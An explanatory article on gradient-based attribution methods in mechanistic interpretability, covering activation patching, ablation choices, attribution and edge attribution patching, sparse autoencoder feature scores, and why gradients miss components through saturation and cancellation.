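# Gradient-based attribution for finding causally important components in neural networks

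## What causal importance means and how interventions measure it

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributes to an output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks by studying their internal parts. A component is any part that researchers can change or remove separately from the rest, from an attention head down to a single neuron or a fragment of a weight matrix.

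An intervention directly tests whether a component matters by changing it, running the network again and measuring how the output changes. Gradient-based methods predict the result without running the intervention. Judging that prediction requires knowing what the intervention would have measured, and researchers can use the same terms for different measurements.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's place in the sequence is called its token position. At each position the model maintains a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. In each layer, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks read from the stream and add their results back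 into it. An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, often thousands of them. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because components only add to the stream, a component's output can reach any later component, even several layers on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows the usual practice of drawing this as a graph. The components are nodes, and an edge runs from one to another if the first one's output can enter the second. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges claimed to be responsible for a given behaviour.

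A component's activation is the list of numbers it outputs on a particular input. Explaining a behaviour also requires a metric, which is a single number computed from the model's output. A single forward pass computes that output from the input. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation gives, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the metric would change if that number moved slightly. A backward pass computes these gradients for every activation in the network at once, by applying the chain rule from the metric back towards the input. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

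### Patching one pair of sentences

Much of the literature uses the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that the sentence has not repeated. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it, partly because the right answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways.

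Wang and colleagues used the logit difference as their main metric, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. They attributed the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass that information to the final position, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the output.

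A component's measured importance depends partly on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference between the right and wrong names to the probability of the right one, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking the difference also cancels out the effects of components that favour both names equally, such as those that register that a name should come next. However, a corrupted run usually puts high probability on the wrong name, so a change that damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the wrong name's logit and improve the logit difference, which can be mistaken for progress towards the right answer.

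Activation patching, the standard intervention, needs two matched inputs. In Nanda's example, the clean input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted input replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", so the correct next word becomes "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Run the model on the clean input and store every activation.
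2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but at one chosen component and position overwrite the activation with the stored clean one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
4. Record the metric again and subtract the value from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

The number from step 4 is the patch effect:

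patch effect of A = metric(corrupted input, with A set to its clean activation) − metric(corrupted input)

Nanda patched the whole residual stream in this way, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the second "John" had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position and stayed there. Positions before the second "John" had no effect at any layer, because the two sentences are identical up to that word. The experiment shows where the model carries the information about which name comes second, but not what the model computes with it. A single pair also gives a noisy measurement, because GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", a third of the total difference of about 3. This bias cancels only when the results are averaged over pairs with the names exchanged.

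One can also run the experiment in reverse, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the version above denoising. The two can identify different components. Suppose that a component C produces the right output only if both A and B supply correct values. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies a correct value. Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so a researcher who runs only one of them can miss part of even a simple mechanism.

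### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is the broader term for removing a component, wholly or partly, or replacing its activation with a baseline value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs no second input, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers, recommends it when no matched pair of inputs exists. But zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation also requires keeping more components to preserve performance.

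Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

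Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the term as a synonym for activation patching. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses it only when the other input is drawn independently at random from the task's inputs, and calls the method counterfactual ablation when the other input is a matched partner of the original.

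Li and Janson also explain why these methods disagree. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the input, and this deletion is what a measure of importance should capture. The replacement can also "spoof" the rest of the network, by supplying information that belongs to a different input or by creating a combination that the network never met in training. To reduce the second effect they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least damage on average. No constant or independent random draw can do less damage, so any further loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They measured every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI:

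| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation is unrelated to the information the component carried. The two methods also rank components differently. With a correlation of 0.59, a component can be near the top of one ranking and much lower in the other. Optimal ablation can still cause spoofing, since every available constant may convey something. It also requires an optimisation run to find the constant.

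### The replacement sets the question

Even with a perfect replacement method, the choice of second input determines which property of the first the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda vary an IOI sentence with the names in the order John, Mary, John. Changing the order to John, Mary, Mary alters both the identity of the indirect object and its place in the sentence, so patching finds components that track either. Changing it to Mary, John, Mary alters the identity but keeps the indirect object in second place, so patching no longer finds components that track only its place. With John, Mary, Alice, no name repeats, so patching finds the components that detect repetition.

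It is easy to create this kind of blind spot by accident. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name, but the name differs from pair to pair. Part of the circuit copies that name to the final token, and the model cannot do the task without this part. Patching within pairs doesn't detect it, because its activation is the same in both prompts. Mean ablation over the whole dataset does, because it replaces that activation with an average over many different names.

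Results also depend on how the input is corrupted. An older technique adds random noise to the token embeddings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than its inventors used, the model can still recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the corruption method could change the conclusion, and it recommends swapping tokens instead of adding noise. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known circuit studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices about what to ablate, what to replace it with, and at which positions. A claim that a head "matters for IOI" is therefore incomplete without a metric, a pair of inputs, a direction and a replacement.

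### Two meanings of "causally important"

So far, a component has counted as important if changing it alone moves the metric a long way. A second line of work uses "causally important" in a stricter sense. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a network's weight matrices into sums of many simple pieces. A piece is causally important on an input if the network requires it to compute its output there, and unimportant to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the output. This definition involves no corrupted input, and it concerns the whole output distribution rather than one chosen number. It also requires no choice of baseline activation, because a piece can be ablated by leaving it out of the sum.

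The two meanings of causal importance can diverge when components interact. Suppose that on some input component A adds 2 to the logit difference, component B subtracts 2, and neither does anything else. Removing A alone lowers the metric by 2, removing B alone raises it by 2, and removing both leaves the output unchanged. Both components are important when measured individually, with effects of opposite sign, but whether either can be ablated "without changing the output" depends on what else is ablated. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found "negative name mover" heads that write against the correct name while the ordinary name movers write in its favour, although the two groups do not cancel exactly.

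In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) address the cancelling pair, A and B, with a stricter test. Components count as unimportant only if any combination of them can be ablated, fully or partly, without changing the output. A and B therefore both count as important, because ablating either one alone changes the output. A weaker test that only ablates all the supposedly unimportant components together could classify both as unimportant, because their effects cancel.

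They argue for the strict version because the lax one can be satisfied by components that have nothing to do with how the network works. One could invent a separate component for every training example, choose its weights so that it reproduces the model's output on that example, and declare it unimportant everywhere else. Switching off all the "unimportant" components at once would then give a perfect match on every example, but the components would just be a lookup table. The strict version rules this out by requiring the output to match even when only some of the unimportant components are off.

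Redundancy can make the two meanings disagree in the opposite way. If either of two components suffices for the output, removing just one changes nothing, so each has a patch effect of zero in a noising experiment. Under the strict definition, at least one must still count as important, because ablating both destroys the behaviour. This is common enough to have caused problems in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that had been doing little took over their function. A small patch effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused.

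Nobody can check the strict definition against every combination of components, because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Bushnaq and colleagues instead test a sample of combinations and train a second network to predict which components can be removed.

### The cost of exact patching

The first meaning takes far less computation to test, but still a lot, because activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component on every input. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and they scored 1,000 examples for each task. Exact patching would have taken between 234,000 and about 1.2 million forward passes per task. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so patching each neuron individually would have taken between 229 million and 350 million passes. Scoring each token position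 separately multiplies these figures by the length of the prompt. There are also many edges to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head at each position of a single 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while a gradient estimate of all the same effects takes about as much compute as four, a 30,000-fold reduction. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and then test individual heads only in the layers that show an effect. But this shortcut can miss two heads in the same layer that push the metric in opposite directions, because the layer's total effect is then small.

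## Estimating every component's effect from one backward pass

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It approximates the metric as a linear function of each activation.

### From a patch to a slope

Let f(a) be the metric on the corrupted input when a researcher sets component A's activation to a and lets everything downstream recompute. The patch effect of A is then f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted). Taylor's theorem expresses f(a_clean) through the value and derivatives of f at a_corrupted:

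f(a_clean) = f(a_corrupted) + ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted) + higher-order terms

Here ∇f is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding up the products. The higher-order terms contain squares and products of the changes, so they matter less when the change is small. Dropping them leaves the estimate:

attribution score of A = ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

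If the activation is a single number, the score is the slope of the metric times the change in the activation. If the activation is a vector, the score is the sum of these products over its entries. The score is exact if the metric changes linearly between the two activations.

One backward pass is enough because all the gradients are derivatives at the same point, the unpatched corrupted run. Each gradient also covers every path from the component to the output, because the chain rule sums the contributions of all paths.

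The gradient always comes from the run that receives the patch. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run, so the gradient comes from the clean run and the change in activation is a_corrupted − a_clean.

### The passes and the memory

In full, the procedure for one pair of inputs is:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input, store the activations and compute the metric.
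3. Run a backward pass from that metric and store the gradient with respect to each activation. (Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, which this method can ignore.)
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the results.

The last step takes negligible time compared with the passes, but it requires memory for three sets of values for the components being scored: the clean activations, the corrupted activations and the gradients. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so on a 100-token prompt each set contains about 31 million numbers. At four bytes per number, the three sets take about 370 megabytes.

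Attention patterns, the weights that each head places on earlier positions, can take far more memory because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. The 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL have 12 million weights at 100 tokens and 1.2 billion at 1,000 tokens, where three copies would fill about 14 gigabytes. An implementation can save memory by multiplying each gradient by the stored change as soon as the backward pass reaches that layer, then discarding the gradient.

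The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching as a way to find a circuit in these three passes. However, the passes only score the components, and someone still has to decide how many to keep.

### Why the gradient alone is not enough

A gradient measures sensitivity, but not how far the activation moves between the two inputs. Suppose one neuron has a gradient of 5 and goes from 1.00 to 1.01, while another has a gradient of 0.5 and goes from 1 to 4. Ranking by gradient puts the first neuron ahead, but its estimated effect (the gradient times the change in activation) is only 0.05, compared with 1.5 for the second.

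The difference is clearest at token positions before the two inputs diverge, where attribution scores and patch effects are both exactly zero but gradients can be large.

The gradient also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Doubling a neuron's output and halving all the weights that later components apply to it leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's gradient halves and its change between inputs doubles, so their product, the attribution score, stays the same.

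Activation size alone is just as misleading. Nanda multiplied each attention weight by its gradient on a single prompt and found that many heads placed large weights on irrelevant tokens, but these weights scored low because their gradients were small. This variant needs no corrupted input. Apart from its sign, the product is a linear estimate of the effect of zero-ablating each attention weight. However, the method also picks up heads that do general work, such as detecting that the next word should be a name, which a matched pair of inputs would have controlled for.

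### The same product in network pruning

The idea of multiplying a gradient by an activation is much older than mechanistic interpretability. It comes from pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster and want to predict which deletions will do the least damage.

In 1988, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus the error with it. To avoid deleting every unit in turn, they attached a coefficient to each unit's output, equal to 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is absent. They estimated relevance as minus the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. Their estimate is therefore an attribution score with the error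 as the metric and zero as the replacement activation.

They also found that the derivative of the squared error shrinks towards zero as a network learns to fit its training data, so they used the absolute error to compute relevance. *Optimal Brain Damage*, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla presented about a year later, dealt with the same problem by applying a second-order Taylor expansion to individual weights of a fully trained network. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the first-order term vanishes and the paper had to use the second-order term. It scored a weight w as h·w²/2, where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w.

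In 2017, Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues returned to the first-order term to prune convolutional networks for images. They pointed out that even when the product of gradient and activation averages to zero over the training data, its absolute value on individual examples does not. In 2019, Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig used the same kind of score to prune attention heads, and circuit researchers later adopted this head score as a baseline. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) describe a form of it in *Automatic Circuit Discovery* that estimates the effect of replacing a head's output with its output on a corrupted input, which is effectively attribution patching for heads.

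The pruning researchers mostly wanted to know which parts a network could lose without doing worse on its whole training distribution. Nanda, who developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022, wanted to know which parts carry one specific difference between two prompts. The calculation is nearly the same, but using a matched pair of prompts and a narrow metric changes which components rank highest.

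### How close the estimate comes

Nanda compared the scores with the actual effects of patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, and for their queries and keys (which together determine where a head attends), values (the information it collects there) and attention patterns. They also agreed well for the outputs of whole attention layers and all but the first MLP layer. The approximation was bad for that layer and for the full residual stream, where a patch replaces a large share of what later layers receive and a linear estimate is therefore inaccurate.

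He recommends using the scores to generate hypotheses, then testing the highest-scoring components by actually patching them. Overestimating a component's effect then only wastes one check, but an important component that scores near zero will be missed because nobody will check it.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first systematic comparison of fast substitutes for activation patching in *AtP* (2024). Attribution patching clearly outperformed the others that they tried. They also found two situations in which it produces important false negatives, which are more harmful here than false positives.

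### One gradient for many edges

Scores for components do not show how the components connect. For that, a researcher can patch an edge, changing the output of an upstream component U only where it enters a downstream component D and leaving it unchanged everywhere else. Exact edge patching is even more expensive than patching components, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Nanda sketched a gradient version, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a method for finding circuits, which they call edge attribution patching. In the noising direction that they use, the formula is:

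score of edge U → D = (U's output on the corrupted input − U's output on the clean input) · (gradient of the metric with respect to D's input, on the clean input)

The gradient in this formula depends on D but not on U. The input to D is a sum, d = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ, because all the earlier components add their outputs to the residual stream. Changing any term by a small amount changes d by the same amount, so the metric's derivative with respect to each term equals its derivative with respect to d. The same gradient at D's input can therefore be used for every edge into D, and only the change in the upstream output differs between edges.

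This gradient must include only effects that pass through D, although other components also take input from the same stream. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the stream that only D receives and differentiating with respect to that copy.

In GPT-2 small, each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers give 28,512 edges. Scoring them all takes only 132 output changes (one for each head in the first 11 layers) and 396 gradients (three for each head in the last 11). One backward pass supplies the information for all the gradients, and a matrix multiplication combines every change with every gradient. The scores of all the edges into a given input, including those from the embedding and the MLP blocks, add up to the score for patching that whole input.

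Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many pairs of inputs, take the absolute value, and keep the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

### Comparison with automated circuit discovery

The main automated method at the time was Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It tests edges one at a time with activation patching, removes an edge if patching it changes the metric by less than a threshold, and tests the next edge in the reduced graph.

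Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand as the ground truth. IOI and Greater-Than use GPT-2 small. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. In Docstring, a four-layer attention-only model continues the documentation of a Python function. At each possible cut-off, Syed and colleagues recorded the share of hand-found edges that a method kept and the share of other edges it kept by mistake. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

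Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks and the largest average. On the remaining task, ACDC did better when its metric was the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. Edge attribution patching cannot use that metric. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The same obstacle led LeCun and his co-authors to use second derivatives. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

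The signs of the IOI scores also made sense. Corrupting edges from the name mover heads mostly lowered the estimated logit difference, and corrupting those from the negative name movers mostly raised it. Only six edges outside the circuit found by hand scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

However, the scores were poor estimates of the patch effects. On Docstring, where exact patching of every edge was feasible, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that the scores overstated those effects by about a factor of two. The estimates were worst for edges from the embeddings, where the metric's response flattened out as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

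A poor approximation can still recover circuits well, because the area under the curve depends only on how the estimate ranks the edges. An estimate that doubled every effect would get the same area as an exact one. The ground truth is also a set of edges that people selected, partly by judgement, not a list of measured patch effects. As Syed and colleagues acknowledge, hand-found circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of success.

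ACDC was also a weak baseline by this measure. Atkinson and Prakash's course notes give its area across all the tasks in its own evaluation as 0.596, below the 0.692 of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. So beating ACDC doesn't show that edge attribution patching beats every alternative. However, the notes also report that ACDC did better on networks with scrambled attention weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. Subnetwork probing and the gradient-based head score both found "circuits" in these networks that seemed to perform the task, while ACDC did not.

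The two approaches can also be combined. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues used edge attribution patching to discard most edges, then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the circuit found by hand better than edge attribution patching alone did.

### Scoring features from sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so finding an important one may explain little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied attribution to them. For an activation x, the SAE gives:

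x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of a feature, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero for most features on any one input), b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Including ε makes the equation exact, so one can write x in this form inside the model without changing its output, and then treat each fᵢ as a component. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to fᵢ is the gradient with respect to x, dotted with vᵢ. This gives:

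score of feature i = (change in fᵢ) × (vᵢ · gradient of the metric with respect to x)

The error term ε gets a score in the same way, and the scores of the features and the error add up to the score of x.

Exact patching is impractical here because there are too many features to search. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) counts nearly 600,000 in Pythia-70M, the small language model used in these experiments.

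SAE features also make it easier to work without a corrupted input. Zero is an arbitrary value for a neuron, but *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) argues that it is a reasonable replacement for a feature's activation, because a feature is active only when it makes part of x differ from that part's average. The score for zeroing a feature is −fᵢ times its gradient, which is the same as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance estimate.

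The score for an edge from an upstream feature U to a downstream feature D is the product of the effect of D on the metric, the effect of U on D, and the change in U. The effect of U on D is included because D's activation is not a plain sum of upstream feature activations. Computing it requires a backward pass that starts from D. Marks and colleagues first discard features that score below a threshold, which reduces the number of these passes. For an edge from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next, they also subtract the effects that pass through the attention and MLP blocks in between, because those routes have their own edges.

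They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to preserve half.

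This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. Some of the nodes are error terms, each a whole vector rather than a single number, and removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The plain first-order score matched the exact effects well for most nodes but underestimated them in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore built the circuits with integrated gradients instead, a method that needs more computation because it averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

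A second experiment tested whether the selected features were useful for changing a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. The classifier's circuit narrowed hundreds of thousands of features down to a list short enough for a person to inspect, and that person ablated the features that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

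Researchers also still use the plain first-order version for features. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses it to find features that a model uses to prepare for words it has not yet generated.

### Why the scores of a set do not add up

Adding up the scores of several components can give the wrong estimate of the effect of replacing them together, even when every individual score is exactly right. For example, take a metric M = 2a + ab, where a and b are the activations of two components. On the original input, both equal 1, so M = 3. The replacement values are a = 0 and b = 3.

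| Replaced | Change in activation | Gradient at (1, 1) | Attribution score | Actual change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | −1 | 2 + b = 3 | −3 | from 3 to 0: −3 |
| b only | +2 | a = 1 | +2 | from 3 to 5: +2 |
| both | −1 and +2 | | sum of scores: −1 | from 3 to 0: −3 |

Both individual scores are exact because M is linear in each activation when the other is fixed. The scores sum to −1, but the joint effect is −3. The missing −2 is the product of the two changes, (−1) × (+2), which comes from the ab term. Each score is calculated with the other activation at its original value, but once a is zero, changing b has no effect.

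Exact activation patching would give the same two numbers, −3 and +2, so estimating the individual effects more accurately does not solve the problem. Products like ab are common in transformers because every attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values.

Summed scores can also be wrong when no product is involved. If a head in layer 7 affects the output only through a head in layer 8, the whole effect appears in both heads' scores, and adding them counts it twice. Nanda therefore adds scores only within a single layer, where the total equals the score of the whole layer. This total is still only a first-order estimate of the effect of patching the layer.

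One remedy is to replace components in sequence and recompute the gradients after each step. In the example, replacing a first gives −3. The gradient with respect to b is then 0, so b adds nothing and the total is correctly −3. Replacing b first gives +2. The gradient with respect to a is then 5, so replacing a gives −5 and the total is again −3. But a contributes −3 in one order and −5 in the other, so its contribution depends on what else has already been replaced. Nanda suggests a similar procedure when some of the interacting components are already known, which is to patch those first and then compute new scores for the rest. Each new set of scores requires another forward and backward pass.

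## Why a gradient can miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of false negatives in attribution patching (AtP), which are important components that it scores near zero. In saturation, the gradient is almost zero at the starting point even though the full patch has a large effect. In cancellation, two large effects of opposite sign nearly offset each other, so a small error in either can distort the total. Their method AtP* adds a fix for each.

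### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each earlier position a score, the dot product of the current position's query and the earlier position's key. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes only one key, the weight on that key's position follows a curve called the sigmoid:

weight = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the position's score minus a constant that depends on the other positions' scores. The slope of the curve is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)). It peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the starting value by the change in z:

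| Starting z | Patched z | Slope at start | Estimated change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.197 | −0.098 | −0.109 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.000045 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.25 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

The estimate is close for the small change from 1 to 0.5. When the value changes from 10 to −10, the head stops attending to the position, but the estimate is about 1,100 times too small. The last two rows use the same two values in opposite directions. Starting at 10 produces a false negative, while starting at 0 produces a fivefold overestimate, which verification would catch. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs can therefore change which components the method misses.

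A tiny gradient is misleading only if the patch is large enough to leave the flat part of the curve. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once the attention score has moved by about log(1/α), which is a shift of about 10 for a weight of 0.000045. A shift of 3 would raise that weight only to 0.0009, and an attribution score near zero would then be correct. In the paper's measurements, 90% of the effect of patching a whole hidden state remained when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in those weights.

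Kramár and colleagues ranked the attention components of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, by true effect and by attribution score. Many of the worst misses were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight. Values and head outputs enter the calculation after the softmax, so they do not pass through it. Neurons also have a nonlinear activation function, but Kramár and colleagues avoid its flat regions by scoring each neuron's output after the function. Patching a neuron before or after the function has the same actual effect, but the linear estimate is more accurate after it.

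### Recomputing the softmax

The first repair calculates the change in attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For queries, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean input and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the head would have if only that query were patched.
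4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, and add up the results.

For the patch from 10 to −10, step 4 uses the true change of −0.9999 instead of the linear estimate of −0.0009. The gradient in step 4 does not include the slope of this softmax, so saturation does not shrink that gradient.

Keys are harder because each one affects the attention of every later position. With T tokens, the obvious method computes up to T new weights for each key-query pair, so the computation grows with T³. Kramár and colleagues reduce this by using the fact that changing one score leaves all the other weights in the same proportions to each other. If the weight on the patched position rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the others must sum to 0.4 instead of 0.8, so each of them halves. One new weight therefore determines the rest, and the computation grows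 only with T². The repair for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

On a pair of prompts about cities and countries, this repair accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components.

### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components compute. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of about 4%, the attribution score is 0.01, a fifth of the true value. With an indirect effect of +0.95, the same percentage error would only change the score from 1.95 to 1.99.

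Cancellation can arise when later components compensate for a patched one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. The second repair, GradDrop, disrupts it by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time:

1. Run a backward pass with the gradient set to zero at the output of the first layer. This removes every effect that passes through that layer and keeps the others.
2. Score every component with this gradient and take the absolute values.
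3. Do the same for each of the model's L layers.
4. For each component, add up the L scores and divide by L − 1. The divisor is not L because blocking a component's own layer always gives it a score of zero.

Suppose the component in the example belongs to a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes entirely through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the score is 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The final score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, which is ten times the original score and twice the true effect. GradDrop makes the component more likely to rank high enough for someone to patch it, but doesn't necessarily estimate the size of its effect more accurately.

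GradDrop needs L extra backward passes for a model with L layers, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the implementation reuses intermediate results. With reuse, Pythia-12B's 36 layers require the equivalent of 18.5 backward passes, compared with one for plain attribution patching.

To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three worst-missed neurons that GradDrop corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation could explain the miss only if two indirect effects opposed each other.

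### The cost of finding the top components

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched corrupted activations into clean runs and used the negative log probability of the correct next token as the metric. They scored neurons separately from attention components (queries, keys, values and head outputs), and counted each token position as a separate component.

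| Prompts | Clean input | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|
| City pair | Barcelona, with "Spain" as the answer | Beijing, with "China" as the answer |
| IOI pair | Michael gives a drink to Jessica | Ashley gives a drink to Michael |
| Random pair | A passage of ordinary text | An unrelated passage |
| IOI set, 120 pairs | Two names, one repeated | Three different names |
| Article set, 100 pairs | A noun that takes "a" | A noun that takes "an" |

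Attribution patching has been compared with four methods that use no gradients. The simplest method patches components one by one in an arbitrary order. "Subsampling" patches many random sets of components and infers each component's effect from the results. "Blocks" patches fixed groups, then tests the individual members of the groups that had the largest effects. "Hierarchical" does the same with groups nested inside larger groups. The last three methods assume that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its components' individual effects.

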